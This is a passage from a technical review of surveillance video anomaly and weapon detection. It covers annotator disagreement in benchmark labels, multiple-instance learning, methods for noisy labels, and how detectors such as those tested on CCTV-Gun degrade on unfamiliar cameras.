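If one annotator stops marking when the robber leaves and another includes the injured shopkeeper, a high score for the shopkeeper's injury is a false alarm by the first set of labels and a correct detection by the second. Liu and colleagues therefore scored ten published detectors against each round of labels separately and averaged the results. On UCF-Crime they left out the three theft classes. These are the scores of six of the detectors, with their rank among all ten:

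| Detector | AUC, original labels | AUC, averaged | AP, original labels | AP, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlanceVAD | 0.937 (1st) | 0.906 (3rd) | 0.484 (1st) | 0.558 (1st) |
| CLIP-TSA | 0.900 (2nd) | 0.913 (1st) | 0.272 (6th) | 0.470 (4th) |
| HolmesVAU | 0.893 (3rd) | 0.912 (2nd) | 0.321 (3rd) | 0.547 (2nd) |
| VadCLIP | 0.889 (5th) | 0.900 (4th) | 0.254 (8th) | 0.486 (3rd) |
| LAVAD | 0.856 (8th) | 0.842 (10th) | 0.336 (2nd) | 0.446 (5th) |
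| MGFN | 0.820 (10th) | 0.863 (7th) | 0.216 (10th) | 0.384 (10th) |

By AP, LAVAD ranked well ahead of VadCLIP with the original labels and behind it with the averaged ones. AP generally rose with the averaged labels, but a high AP also became easier to reach, so the rise doesn't mean that the detectors are better than people thought. The AP of random scores, which is roughly the share of abnormal frames, went from 0.075 to 0.135. This implies that the three newer rounds marked about twice as much footage as the original annotators did. On XD-Violence, where annotators agreed more, only two neighbouring detectors swapped places in the AP ranking, and on MSAD the ranking stayed the same.

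New labels can also favour the detector of the team that commissioned them. The basic version of Jain and colleagues' detector rose from an AUC of 84.49% and sixth place with the original labels to 89.96% and first place with their new ones. CLIP-TSA fell from 87.58% to 73.20% in the same comparison, which seems inconsistent with its high average in the table above. The new labels were one of the four rounds, so with an AUC that low, the two remaining rounds would have had to average above 100%, which is impossible. Leaving out the theft videos could explain some of the gap, but the two teams probably ran the model differently.

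In *Cog-VADU*, Wani, Atito and colleagues (2026) relabelled UCF-Crime and XD-Violence to count the aftermath of every event as abnormal. On XD-Violence, their own system's average precision rose from 65% to 95%, while an older detector, UR-DMU, improved only from 82% to 85%. On UCF-Crime, UR-DMU scored higher than their system with both the old and new labels. They relabelled the videos by hand, without consulting any model, and published scores for both sets of labels. But they chose the new rule, which rewards flagging the aftermath, after noticing that the old labels penalised systems like theirs for doing so. The new rule may suit an operator who wants to find injured people, but not one who wants an alert only while an attack is under way.

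Models can also learn the habits of a particular group of annotators. *SULAND v2* (2026), an audit of a dataset of landmine photographs, warns that a model trained and tested on the same version of the labels may score well partly because it reproduces that version's conventions. Penquitt and colleagues' results for KITTI are consistent with this. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, had an AP of 78.5 when tested against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook RT-DETR. On COCO, most detectors lost about four or five points and their order hardly changed.

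### What more care can and cannot fix

Some errors are oversights. Wani and colleagues found that when an act was repeated within a video, such as a second blow or shot, the original annotators had often marked only the first occurrence. Annotators can correct these omissions without redefining violence. For bounding boxes, careful relabelling can leave few omissions when the task is narrow. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that after the pedestrians in KITTI were relabelled, experts checked 200 random images and found only two in which a person was arguably missing.

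The result was less complete with more classes. Penquitt and colleagues had experts look for every visible object and found that the original labels had missed 13% of the objects in COCO and 42% in KITTI. After the extra passes, the new labels still missed 6% in COCO and 12% in KITTI.

Software can help choose which labels to recheck. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang's *Confident Learning* (2021) is an early example for images with one label each. Datasets with bounding boxes are harder to check. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) found wrong classes reliably but had difficulty with misplaced boxes. Penquitt and colleagues tested several methods on the real errors in COCO. The best was to review the objects that a detector had found with the most confidence but the annotators had not labelled. At its best setting, 38% of the flagged cases were real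 errors, and the method caught 51% of all errors. It can miss a gun that both the detector and the annotator overlooked.

Settling disagreement about when an event ends requires deciding what the alert is for. A written rule helps but still leaves room for judgement. Jain and colleagues and Wani and colleagues both set out to include the consequences of an event in their labels for UCF-Crime. Jain and colleagues, who also counted the lead-up, more than doubled the number of abnormal frames, while Wani and colleagues increased it by 39%.

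No rule can settle whether the person with the bag has paid. A label could record this doubt, for example by stating that 7 of 11 viewers saw a theft, and Penquitt and colleagues store their labels in this form. Dataset makers may prefer to remove the difficult cases. For *TAU-Bench*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people sort a sample of videos into "normal", "ambiguous anomaly" and "absolute anomaly", and trained a filter on their answers. Annotators later discarded videos that were still ambiguous or had other defects, leaving 1,118 of 4,448 candidates. This makes the labels cleaner, but a shop's camera will still film people putting clothes into bags, and a detector's score on the remaining videos gives little idea of how it would handle such cases.

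## Can training make up for wrong or coarse labels?

Suppose a 60-second video contains a 6-second robbery and has only the label "robbery". If a program copies that label to every second, 54 of the 60 labels, or 90%, are wrong. Copying labels this way can only mislabel normal seconds as crime, because a video correctly labelled "normal" contains no crime. Some researchers have the model select the part of the video that the label refers to. Others copy the label to every part and then try to correct the mistakes.

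### Learning from the highest-scoring segment

Letting the model choose is known as multiple-instance learning, and Sultani and colleagues built their detector on it. They treat a video as a bag and its 32 segments as the items inside. The label "abnormal" means only that at least one item in the bag is abnormal. A network that already recognises actions in video turns each segment into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a small second network turns that list into a score *f* between 0 and 1. Training compares an abnormal video with a normal one and minimises this loss:

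max(0, 1 − max *f*(abnormal) + max *f*(normal)) + λ₁ · Σ (*f*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ₊₁)² + λ₂ · Σ *f*ᵢ

The part before the sums is the ranking loss. It uses only the highest score in each video and shrinks as the abnormal video's highest score rises above the normal video's. Both sums run over the abnormal video. The smoothness term, with λ₁, penalises jumps between neighbouring segments, because events take time. The sparsity term, with λ₂, penalises high scores, because most of the video is probably harmless.

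In an example with two videos of four segments each, the abnormal video scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, and the normal one 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The ranking loss uses the highest score from each video, so it is 1 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9. For the abnormal video, the squared differences between neighboring scores (the smoothness term) sum to 0.14, and the scores themselves (the sparsity term) sum to 1.5. Sultani and colleagues set the weight λ of both terms to 0.00008, so together they add only about 0.0001 to the loss. The update therefore mainly raises the 0.6 and lowers the 0.5, with the top segment of the normal video serving as a hard negative. If the two scores become 0.65 and 0.45, the ranking loss falls to 0.8. Although the smoothness and sparsity terms are small, adding them raised the AUC on UCF-Crime from 74.4% to 75.4%.

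This loss does not check whether the segment that scored 0.6 shows the crime. Suppose the robbery is in the second segment, which scored 0.3, and the third shows a police car arriving. The update raises the score for police cars, so the third segment is more likely to score highest again, while the robbery has almost no influence on training. Normal videos can correct the mistake only if they also show police cars. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GlanceVAD* that this kind of unreliable selection causes detectors to react to the surroundings of an event. Many later methods average the scores of several top segments so that a single bad choice matters less.

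The fixed number of segments causes a separate problem. Each of the 32 segments lasts 7.5 seconds in a four-minute video but nearly two minutes in an hour-long recording. Averaging over a segment that long can hide a single punch.

### Treating coarse labels as wrong labels

The survey *Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Jiang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes inexact labels, which are too coarse, from inaccurate ones, which are wrong. Copying a video's label to all its segments turns an inexact label into many inaccurate ones, but a model can still learn to score crimes above harmless moments if harmless moments look the same in normal and abnormal videos. Suppose that half of the training footage comes from normal videos and half from abnormal ones, and that 90% of the abnormal half is harmless. Then 47% of harmless moments (0.9/1.9) have the label "abnormal", compared with 100%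 of the crimes. By the noise formula, a model with enough data would score harmless moments at 0.47 and crimes at 1, which is the right order. The argument fails if the two halves look different, for instance because the crimes happened in other places, since the model can then give whole videos a high score.

Zhong and colleagues start from copied labels and clean them in a loop:

1. They train an action classifier on short clips, each with the label of its video.
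2. The classifier scores every clip of the abnormal videos ten times, on different crops and mirror images. If the ten scores are close together, the researchers treat their average as reliable.
3. A second network, the cleaner, learns to reproduce the reliable scores. It works on two graphs that link the clips of a video. In one, clips that look alike have stronger links. In the other, the strength depends on time and falls from 0.37 for neighbouring clips to 0.14 for clips two places apart. Through these links, reliable scores influence the unreliable ones.
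4. The classifier trains again with the cleaner's output as its labels, and the loop restarts.

On UCF-Crime, cleaning the labels raised the AUC of a classifier that used only motion from 70.9% to 78.1%. The best version, which used ordinary colour frames, reached 82.1%. When Zhong and colleagues used one graph at a time and made all its links equally strong, the motion classifier's AUC fell to between 67% and 68%, below the result with uncorrected labels. Even with proper links, the cleaner can spread a label too far. In a video of a student jumping over a rail, the graph based on appearance also marked the run-up and the slowing down. Cleaning also cannot supply examples that the training set lacks. The final classifier missed an entire arrest in a laundromat, and the researchers noticed that the arrests in the training videos took place on highways or at checkout counters.

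Clustering is a simpler way to clean labels. *Cleaning Label Noise with Clusters for Minimally Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, 2021) splits the segments of each abnormal video into two groups by similarity. The group that better matches the network's current high scores is labelled "abnormal", and the other "normal". Without these new labels, AUC on UCF-Crime fell from 78.3% to 76.6%. But clustering always produces two groups, and in some videos these may separate an empty shop from a busy one rather than normal events from abnormal ones. *CLAWS* (Zaheer, Mahmood and colleagues, 2020) keeps the original labels and adds a loss term that pushes the two groups apart in abnormal videos and together in normal ones.

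Feng, Hong and Zheng (2021), in *MIST*, combine both approaches. They first train a multiple-instance model on UCF-Crime, averaging scores over three consecutive clips because they assume a real event lasts at least that long. This model then scores every clip in the abnormal videos. They smooth the scores, stretch them to run from 0 to 1 within each video, and use them as labels to retrain the network that extracts features from the footage. The final AUC was 82.3%, compared with 73.3% when they trained the same network by giving each clip its video's label. However, the stretching makes the first model's mistakes more serious. If that model gives the clips in a video only low scores, from 0.10 to 0.30, the clip with 0.30 still gets the label 1.

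These were the reported AUCs, in percent:

| Source | Year | Approach | UCF-Crime | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sultani and colleagues | 2018 | Highest-scoring segment | 75.4 | 86.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 2019 | Graph-based cleaner | 82.1 | 84.4 |
| Zaheer and colleagues | 2020 | Clustering as a loss term | 83.0 | 89.7 |
| Zaheer and colleagues | 2021 | Clustering to make labels | 78.3 | 84.2 |
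| Feng and colleagues | 2021 | Self-generated labels | 82.3 | 94.8 |

### Where the task stands in 2026

Scores have continued to rise. *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 87.2% on UCF-Crime with whole-video labels, 0.27 points above the previous best under the same conditions. Reported scores reach 91.6% with additional kinds of input or more elaborate networks.

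Small gains of this kind may well be meaningless. In *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026) resampled the 290 test videos 1,000 times with replacement and compared 16 trained models on each sample. Among models built on the same features, they could not separate any two that differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points. They also compared abnormal frames only with normal frames from the same video, which is closer to what multiple-instance learning is meant to achieve. On this measure, 15 of the 16 models scored between 67% and 80%, where 50% is chance. VadCLIP fell from 87.8% to 67.6%. Current models are therefore much better at ranking frames across the whole test set than at finding the moment of the crime within a video.

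In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) reran several methods on the same video features. They scored each model at the end of training, whereas many earlier authors had reported the best test-set result from any point in training. AR-Net had the highest average precision among the multiple-instance methods, 0.441. This 2020 model adds one term to the ranking loss to keep the features of normal segments close together. Sultani and colleagues' original method scored 0.398, ahead of the graph-based cleaner (0.351) and the newer MGFN (0.308). DeepSAD, a general anomaly detector not designed specifically for video, scored 0.453 on plain copied labels. Its lead over AR-Net is small, but it suggests that many of the techniques designed for coarse labels add little once the features are good.

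### General methods for wrong labels

Other methods can work with any detector, including one that draws boxes around weapons. Loss correction uses a noise matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each label. If labellers miss 40% of guns and wrongly label 1% of harmless frames, the matrix is:

| | Label "gun" | Label "no gun" |
|---|---|---|
| Gun in frame | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| No gun in frame | 0.01 | 0.99 |

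During training, the program converts the model's output into the probability of each label from such labellers, and calculates the loss from that. If the model gives a frame a gun probability of 0.95, the probability of the label "gun" is 0.95 · 0.60 + 0.05 · 0.01 = 0.57. If the labeller missed the gun, the correction reduces the usual logarithmic loss for the model's correct detection from −ln 0.05, or 3.0, to −ln 0.43, or 0.84.

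Loss correction assumes that the error rates are known and depend only on the true class. If labellers missed 60% of distant guns but no nearby ones, and half of all guns were distant, the correction would use the average miss rate of 30% for both. Even with unlimited data, the model would then score an unmistakable distant gun at 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, instead of 1. It would score a nearby object with a 0.35 probability of being a gun at 0.35/0.7, or 0.50.

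Confident learning, the method of Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, looks for individual label errors. It scores every example with a model that did not train on that example. The threshold for the "gun" class is the average "gun" score of all examples labelled "gun", and the "no gun" threshold is calculated the same way. If an example has one label but its score for the other class reaches that class's threshold, the method counts it as a probable error. These counts give an estimate of the noise matrix, and the developer can remove the flagged examples before retraining. The method again assumes that error rates depend on the class, and it needs a model that is already fairly good. If the model gives a dark, distant pistol a gun score of 0.05, the method may flag the correct label "gun" as readily as it would flag a phone mislabelled "gun".

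Yao and colleagues tested Cleanlab, software for this kind of cleaning, on tables of data with artificial label errors. When the errors were normal examples labelled as anomalies, cleaning raised the average precision of the two models most sensitive to noise by 8 to 10 points, but lowered that of TabPFN, which tolerates noise well, by 3 points. The researchers think the software removed difficult but valuable examples. When the errors were anomalies labelled as normal, as when a labeller overlooks a gun, cleaning changed every model's score by less than 1 point.

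In co-teaching, two networks with different starting weights filter each other's data. From each small batch, each network picks the examples on which its loss is lowest, and the other network trains on those. The share they keep gradually falls to match the estimated share of correct labels. The method relies on the fact that networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a low loss early in training suggests a correct label. Using two networks makes each one less likely to keep confirming its own mistakes.

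Rare threats can also have a high loss because the networks have seen few of them. If a batch of 100 clips contains three shootings and the estimated error rate is 10%, the networks discard the ten clips with the highest loss, which may include all three shootings. Systematic errors are worse. If 60% of distant guns are labeled "no gun", both networks will learn to score such guns at about 0.40. The loss is then 0.51 for the wrong label and 0.92 for the correct one, so the filter tends to keep the wrong labels and discard the right ones. At least for rare classes, it is safer to have a person check the clips these methods flag than to delete them automatically.

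### What do finer labels buy?

The clearest evidence that finer labels help comes from Zhang and colleagues, who added one mark per event to the training videos of UCF-Crime and XD-Violence. An annotator clicks once at any point during each event, for an average of 2.5 marks per abnormal video in UCF-Crime. In training, each mark becomes a bell-shaped curve of target scores around the marked moment. The program then extends the target outwards for as long as neighbouring segments score at least 90% as high as the marked one.

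Zhang and colleagues added the marks to existing detectors, so the comparison is fairly direct, although the method of using the marks contributed as well. These are the results for UR-DMU on UCF-Crime:

| Labels for the abnormal training videos | AUC, all test videos | AUC, abnormal test videos only |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-video labels, 25% of videos | 82.6% | 63.3% |
| Whole-video labels, all videos | 86.5% | 70.5% |
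| One mark per event, 25% of videos | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| One mark per event, all videos | 92.0% | 84.9% |

Training on about 200 videos with marks gave better results than training on 810 without them. The marks also didn't have to be precise. The AUC was still 90.4% when they were randomly shifted by up to 100 frames, or more than three seconds. Zhang and colleagues argue that marking takes little more work than labelling the whole video, since the annotator has to watch it anyway. Their scores don't measure how the detector performs on harmless footage from places where its training videos showed crimes.

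The case for full start and end times is weaker. Feng and colleagues list an earlier detector that trained on full time spans and reached 70.1% on UCF-Crime, while their own system reached 81.4% with the same type of feature network and only whole-video labels. A detector trained on boxes as well as times reached 82.0%. The training methods differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the labels, but they show that a better method can outweigh finer labels. On a smaller set of videos with boxes, *Weakly-Supervised Spatiotemporal Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 68% for its own method with whole-video labels and about 75% for an older one that was given the location in the picture where the event began. Full time spans also require annotators to decide when an event ends, the point on which they disagree most, while a single mark does not.

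Several annotators can catch more oversights than one. If three people each miss 40% of guns independently, together they will miss only 6.4%. In practice, annotators tend to overlook the same small, dark objects, so the gain is smaller. When they disagree about what an event is, a developer can use the share of votes as the training target, such as 0.64 for theft when 7 of 11 people saw one. Extra annotators are probably most useful for the test videos, which are fewer than the training videos and determine which model appears best. When Abdulaziz and Bondarev rescored their 16 models with labels that combined several annotators' judgements, GS-MoE's score fell from 91.6% to 89.3%, which moved it from first place to joint eighth.

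Vision-language models could take over some of the labelling. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2025) reports that some recent methods already use text or image prompts describing normal behaviour to make self-generated labels more reliable. Borodin and colleagues adapted small vision-language models to UCF-Crime and matched or exceeded established methods in some cases. However, their models only decide whether a whole video is normal, so their output is no finer than the label the video already has.

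More encouragingly, *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 86.1% on UCF-Crime without any training on the dataset, close to the 87.3% of a trained detector in the same test. Anomaly scores this accurate could serve as draft labels for an annotator to correct. But the test used only 32 frames from any video of a minute or longer. In a four-minute video that is one frame every 7.5 seconds, so a labelling system that sampled footage this way could miss a brief shooting. Sampling frames more often would help with brief events, but it would not help the system label thefts that look like shopping.

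## What happens when the cameras differ from the training footage?

Researchers usually train and test a detector on footage from the same collection. That collection rarely includes footage from a customer's cameras, so the detector may do much worse at the customer's site than its published scores suggest. The new footage can differ in how it looks, how often threats occur and what counts as a threat, and a single site may differ in all three ways.

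### Three kinds of distribution shift

The same events can look different when the camera or conditions change. A camera high on a wall films people from above, many cameras switch to grey infrared images at night, and raindrops smear the view. In *OD-VIRAT*, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find people, vehicles and carried objects in daytime footage, most of it from cameras on top of buildings. They then added noise, motion blur, artificial snow or distortion to the test images, each at five strengths. The best detector's mean AP fell from 75.0 to 49.0. The drop was much larger for small objects (64.9 to 30.7) than for large ones (97.5 to 87.0), and weapons in security footage are usually small. The best detector's lead over RTMDet, another model, shrank from 16 points to 2, so a buyer who chooses by scores on clean images may gain little when the images are poor.

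A shift in prevalence means the event is more or less common at the site than in the training footage. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) compared four public collections of anomaly footage and found that the share of abnormal test frames ranged from 5.9% to 82.0%. Such differences make scores misleading even if guns and phones look the same in both places. Suppose half of the training frames show a gun and the model gives a certain shape a score of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1. If only one frame in ten shows a gun at the site, the starting odds there are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. The correct odds for the same shape are 9 · 1/9 = 1, or a probability of 0.5. A developer who knows both prevalences can make this correction without retraining.

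When the definition of a threat changes, the correct label for the same image can change too. A cyclist on a footpath is an abnormal event in the ShanghaiTech dataset but ordinary traffic in many parks. Tests that use one dataset for training and another for scoring often don't separate this change from changes in how the footage looks. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that datasets name, split and merge classes differently, so a detector can give a sensible label and still be marked wrong.

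The weapons people use also vary by region. Mandal and colleagues filmed their own footage of rods and sticks because public weapon datasets, which come mostly from outside India, hardly cover them. A detector trained only on those datasets can't be expected to detect an iron rod. Even with the added images, blunt objects remained their detector's weakest class. They didn't test it on a separate set of security camera footage, so it isn't clear how much those images reduced the regional gap.

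### What replaces footage of real attacks

Attacks are rare, and cameras record few of them well. *Active shooter detection and robust tracking utilizing supplemental synthetic data* (Waite, Feng and colleagues, 2023) cites at least 149 public mass shootings with four or more people killed in the United States since 1982. Most of the public footage of shooters that the team found was low-quality and cut into short, disconnected clips. Staging a shooting in a public building raises privacy concerns for the building and the participants. *Unified Physical Threat Monitoring System Aided by Virtual Building Simulation* (Li and Norton, 2022) notes that starting a fire in a hospital to test the cameras is unrealistic.

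Developers therefore use substitutes, which differ from security footage in different ways. *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (2021) describes a collection of about 51,000 images, most of them from an online database of firearms in films. But films are seldom shot from ceiling height, and Waite and colleagues note that from some angles a handgun is just a dark rectangle, much like a smartphone. Another collection has 9,100 images from online gun catalogues and advertisements, which are meant to show the gun clearly.

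*Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) uses images from YouTube and a video game because real security footage of handguns was hard to find. It has 952 images from 12 YouTube clips, including shooting practice, and 650 from *Watch Dogs 2*, with the virtual camera circling the main character at two heights. Game engines can also produce images in bulk, and *YouTube-GDD* mentions a set of 35,000 rendered gun images. *YouTube-GDD* itself uses real videos because of the gap between rendered images and real scenes.

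Footage of actors in front of real security cameras comes closest to footage of real threats, but it often covers very few places. One early dataset used a single actor in a single room. Even in more varied footage, actors may hold a gun more openly than a robber would.

### CCTV-Gun: from staged attacks to real crimes

Yellapragada and colleagues created CCTV-Gun to test handgun detectors on security footage, including footage from sources the detectors had not trained on. They chose 7,767 images from three existing collections, leaving out 4,954 stock photographs. Boxes mark the handguns and people in the images. In the Monash Gun Dataset, people act out crimes in indoor and outdoor settings. In the US Real-time Gun Detection dataset (USRT), hired people carry weapons past three cameras in a mock attack. The third collection, UCF-Crime, provides footage of real crimes, including 57 robberies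 and 17 shootings used in CCTV-Gun.

| Source | Images | Images with a handgun | Image size in pixels | Backgrounds | Average handgun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monash (staged) | 2,857 | 2,852 | 512 × 512 | 41 | 25 pixels |
| USRT (staged) | 3,294 | 1,115 | 1,920 × 1,080 | 3 | 47 pixels |
| UCF-Crime (real) | 1,616 | 1,597 | 320 × 240 | 76 | 16 pixels |

They trained five detectors: Deformable DETR, DetectoRS and three versions of Faster R-CNN, each with a different network for extracting features. All five started from weights that had already learned everyday objects from COCO. The table gives their handgun AP on UCF-Crime, on a scale from 0 to 100 and at an IoU limit of 0.5:

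| Detector | Trained on UCF-Crime | Trained on the two staged sources | Trained on the staged sources, then on UCF-Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet50) | 43.4 | 3.7 | 32.2 |
| Deformable DETR | 48.4 | 11.7 | 43.2 |
| DetectoRS | 54.5 | 10.3 | 50.8 |
| Faster R-CNN (Swin-T) | 57.4 | 6.8 | 47.5 |
| Faster R-CNN (ConvNeXt-T) | 56.7 | 7.7 | 56.7 |

Detectors trained only on staged attacks were nearly useless on real ones. The target was a handgun in every case, so the difference comes mainly from appearance. AP for people also fell, from 86.5–89.5 to 16.0–64.4, although people are much larger than guns and common in COCO. The staged training may even have weakened the detectors' existing ability to detect people.

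Gun size probably explains less of the gap than it seems to. A 16-pixel gun takes up 5% of the width of a 320-pixel frame, while a 47-pixel gun takes up only 2.4% of a 1,920-pixel frame. Detectors usually resize all images to a common size, which would leave the guns in UCF-Crime no smaller than those in the staged footage, but much blurrier. Hands also hide many of the UCF-Crime guns. Shrinking and blurring the staged images before training might therefore narrow the gap, but it would not change how the actors hold their guns.

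The gap between the first two columns of results is only approximate, because they come from different test images. Yellapragada and colleagues tested the detectors trained on staged footage on all 1,616 images from UCF-Crime. For the detectors trained on UCF-Crime, they set aside 185 of those images for testing and trained on the rest. The scores in the first column may also be too high. The researchers took two frames a second from 74 videos, about 22 frames per video on average. Both versions of their paper give the number of images in each part of the split, but not whether they kept each video's frames together. If they split the frames at random, nearly every test image would have had close neighbours in the training set, some only half a second away. This wouldn't affect the second column, because those detectors had not trained on any frames from UCF-Crime.

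The results in the third column are more surprising. Compared with the first column, training on staged gun footage before real footage lowered AP for four of the five detectors, by 3.7 to 11.2 points, and left the fifth unchanged. This comparison is fairer because both columns use the same 185 test images. Yellapragada and colleagues suggest that the staged images were too few to be useful for pre-training. The staged images also came from only 44 backgrounds, so the detectors may have lost some of the variety they had learned from COCO.

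Training on gun footage from USRT and UCF-Crime before Monash, the easiest source, improved four of five detectors on Monash by 0.2 to 1.2 points and lowered the fifth by 1.4. On USRT, the table in the paper shows three gains and two losses. Detectors with no training on the target source also scored higher on staged footage. On Monash they reached an AP of 47.8 to 61.2, compared with 86.8 to 91.7 after training on it. On USRT they reached 15.9 to 27.3, compared with 36.5 to 48.9.

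### Fights and abnormal events on unfamiliar cameras

Violence detectors show a similar pattern. Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance*, used 6,105 clips from three public datasets, each labelled "normal" or "violence". SCVD contains footage in the style of city security cameras, RWF-2000 contains surveillance clips of fights and ordinary scenes, and Real-Life Violence Situations (RLV) draws on mixed sources. These are the accuracies of the model that did best overall, in percent:

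| Training footage | Tested on SCVD | Tested on RWF-2000 | Tested on RLV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCVD only | 99.4 | 63.6 | 62.7 |
| RWF-2000 only | 67.9 | 82.8 | 69.7 |
| RLV only | 63.2 | 60.9 | 96.7 |
| The two other datasets | 73.8 | 66.7 | 78.0 |
| All three datasets | 99.4 | 82.8 | 97.7 |

A model trained on SCVD was almost perfect on that dataset but got more than a third of the clips wrong in the other two. Some of that drop in accuracy probably comes from the threshold. On RLV, the model's accuracy was 62.7% but its AUC was 0.843, so it usually ranked violent clips above normal ones, and a new threshold should recover part of the accuracy. On RWF-2000 its AUC was 0.711, so a new threshold should recover less.

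The loss of accuracy can be smaller. Dumitru and Spînu trained an action recogniser to distinguish fights, vandalism and normal behaviour, using RWF-2000 and 614 vandalism clips they collected from YouTube. Its accuracy was 94.3% on held-out clips from those sources and 86.7% on 150 clips from UCF-Crime, where it correctly classified 82% of the fights and 78% of the vandalism. Most of the actions it missed were far away or very short. It raised no false alarms on the 50 normal clips, but with so few clips, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. UCF-Crime also consists of online videos, so it may resemble the training clips more than footage from a customer's live cameras would.

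Anomaly detectors' scores can fall to chance. Rashidi tested a simple method that stores ordinary frames from one dataset and scores each new frame by how much it differs from the five most similar stored ones. Averaged over four pretrained image networks, the AUC was 0.704 when the stored and test frames came from the same dataset and 0.499 when they came from different ones. DINOv2 had the highest AUC of the four networks on familiar footage but the lowest on unfamiliar footage, falling from 0.725 to 0.490. In some pairings the AUC was as low as 0.34, because the new scene's normal frames looked more unusual than its abnormal ones.

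Rashidi chose this method for its simplicity. It compares whole frames, so a new background is bound to cause errors. This is easy to fix because the method needs no labels. An operator could record ordinary footage from each new camera and use that as the stored set, as long as nothing abnormal happened during the recording.

More elaborate detectors have not solved the problem. *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) presents a detector that trains with whole-video labels and is meant to rely less on the scene. Its AUC was 56.1% when it trained on ShanghaiTech and was tested on UCF-Crime, and 55.9% in the other direction. Both figures beat all the older methods in the comparison but are barely better than chance, whereas the best detectors exceed 87% when they train on UCF-Crime itself. Differences in appearance are only part of the reason, because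 the two datasets also differ in what they count as abnormal. A model trained to flag skateboarders on ShanghaiTech's campus has not learned to recognize the burglaries in UCF-Crime.

### How much does local footage help?

Footage from the site itself is the most reliable remedy in these experiments. In Coşkun and colleagues' table, it helped more than adding variety did. Training on two outside datasets instead of the better one alone raised accuracy on the third by 3 points for RWF-2000, 6 for SCVD and 8 for RLV. Adding clips from the third dataset raised it by a further 16, 26 and 20 points. A model trained on RWF-2000 scored 82.8% on that dataset whether or not it had also trained on the other two.

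Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a small set of new examples. Even a few real examples can make a large difference. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) reports an average precision of 26.6 on real images for a detector fine-tuned only on rendered 3D models. Fine-tuning on 8 real examples instead gave 62.9, and 24 gave 83.1.

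A school that has never had a shooting has no footage of one, but it has plenty of harmless footage. *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* took many of its gun-free examples from the detector's false alarms on the developers' own cameras. Such hard negatives can reduce false alarms at a site, but they can't be used to measure how many guns the detector misses. To measure that, a developer could film people with replica weapons on the customer's cameras. This footage would match the site's camera height, lighting and compression, but not necessarily an attacker's behaviour.

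### Adapting without local examples of threats

Domain adaptation uses unlabelled footage from the site. A common approach trains the network so that its internal description of a frame no longer shows which camera the frame came from. In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, this can reduce the measured difference between the training footage and the site's footage, but it cannot fix a disagreement about what counts as a threat. If guns are much rarer at the site than in the training data, forcing the two sets of descriptions to match may make the descriptions of harmless frames more like those of frames with guns.

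Domain generalisation uses no footage from the site. Developers vary the training images as widely as they can, or train the network to represent frames from several known sources in the same way, and hope that the model works on unknown cameras. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) found little research on this for models that draw boxes around objects. Their task is harder than classifying an image because they must also locate objects of very different sizes. Coşkun and colleagues didn't use any special method for generalisation, but their gains of 3 to 8 points from a second violence dataset give a rough idea of what variety alone can achieve.

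Synthetic data can in principle be varied without limit, and its labels are exact because the software places each gun. Waite and colleagues used it to train a model to detect the whole shooter, whose body often stays in view when the gun does not. They rendered a shooter and fleeing people in Unreal Engine, software for making video games. Some images had realistic surfaces, and others had random colours so that the model could not rely on colour or texture. They also added noise, blur and errors in exposure and colour to some of the realistic images to imitate a real camera.

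Waite and colleagues tested the detectors on 100 real images. Average precision for shooters never exceeded about 0.20 after training on synthetic images alone, but was 0.52 after training on 300 real images alone. The best result, 0.61, came from training on realistic renderings, then on randomly coloured ones and finally on the same 300 real images. They conclude that training on synthetic and then real images is consistently better than training on real images only. Their table does not support this, since the 13 other combinations that used 300 real images all scored below 0.52. Training on 500 real images alone gave a lower score than training on 300, at 0.40, so chance probably had a large influence on all these figures.

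Image generators are a newer source of synthetic data. In the military experiment, the researchers adapted the generator FLUX to the available real samples and added its output to the training images. This improved the detector's AP by about 8% with 8 real samples, but only by about 3% with 24. Detectors trained only on generated images did worse than those trained on the real samples used to adapt the generator.

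Simulation may be more useful for testing the rest of the system. Li and Norton, who work for the video software company Milestone Systems, built a virtual hospital with cameras, door controls and fire sensors, and connected it to the software that guards use. They could repeat a break-in or a fire as often as they liked, move a camera, and check whether the alarm reached the operator. They also rendered people with rifles, pistols, machetes and axes as extra training data, but did not measure how well a detector trained on these images recognised real weapons.

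## Do models learn the threat or the place where it was filmed?

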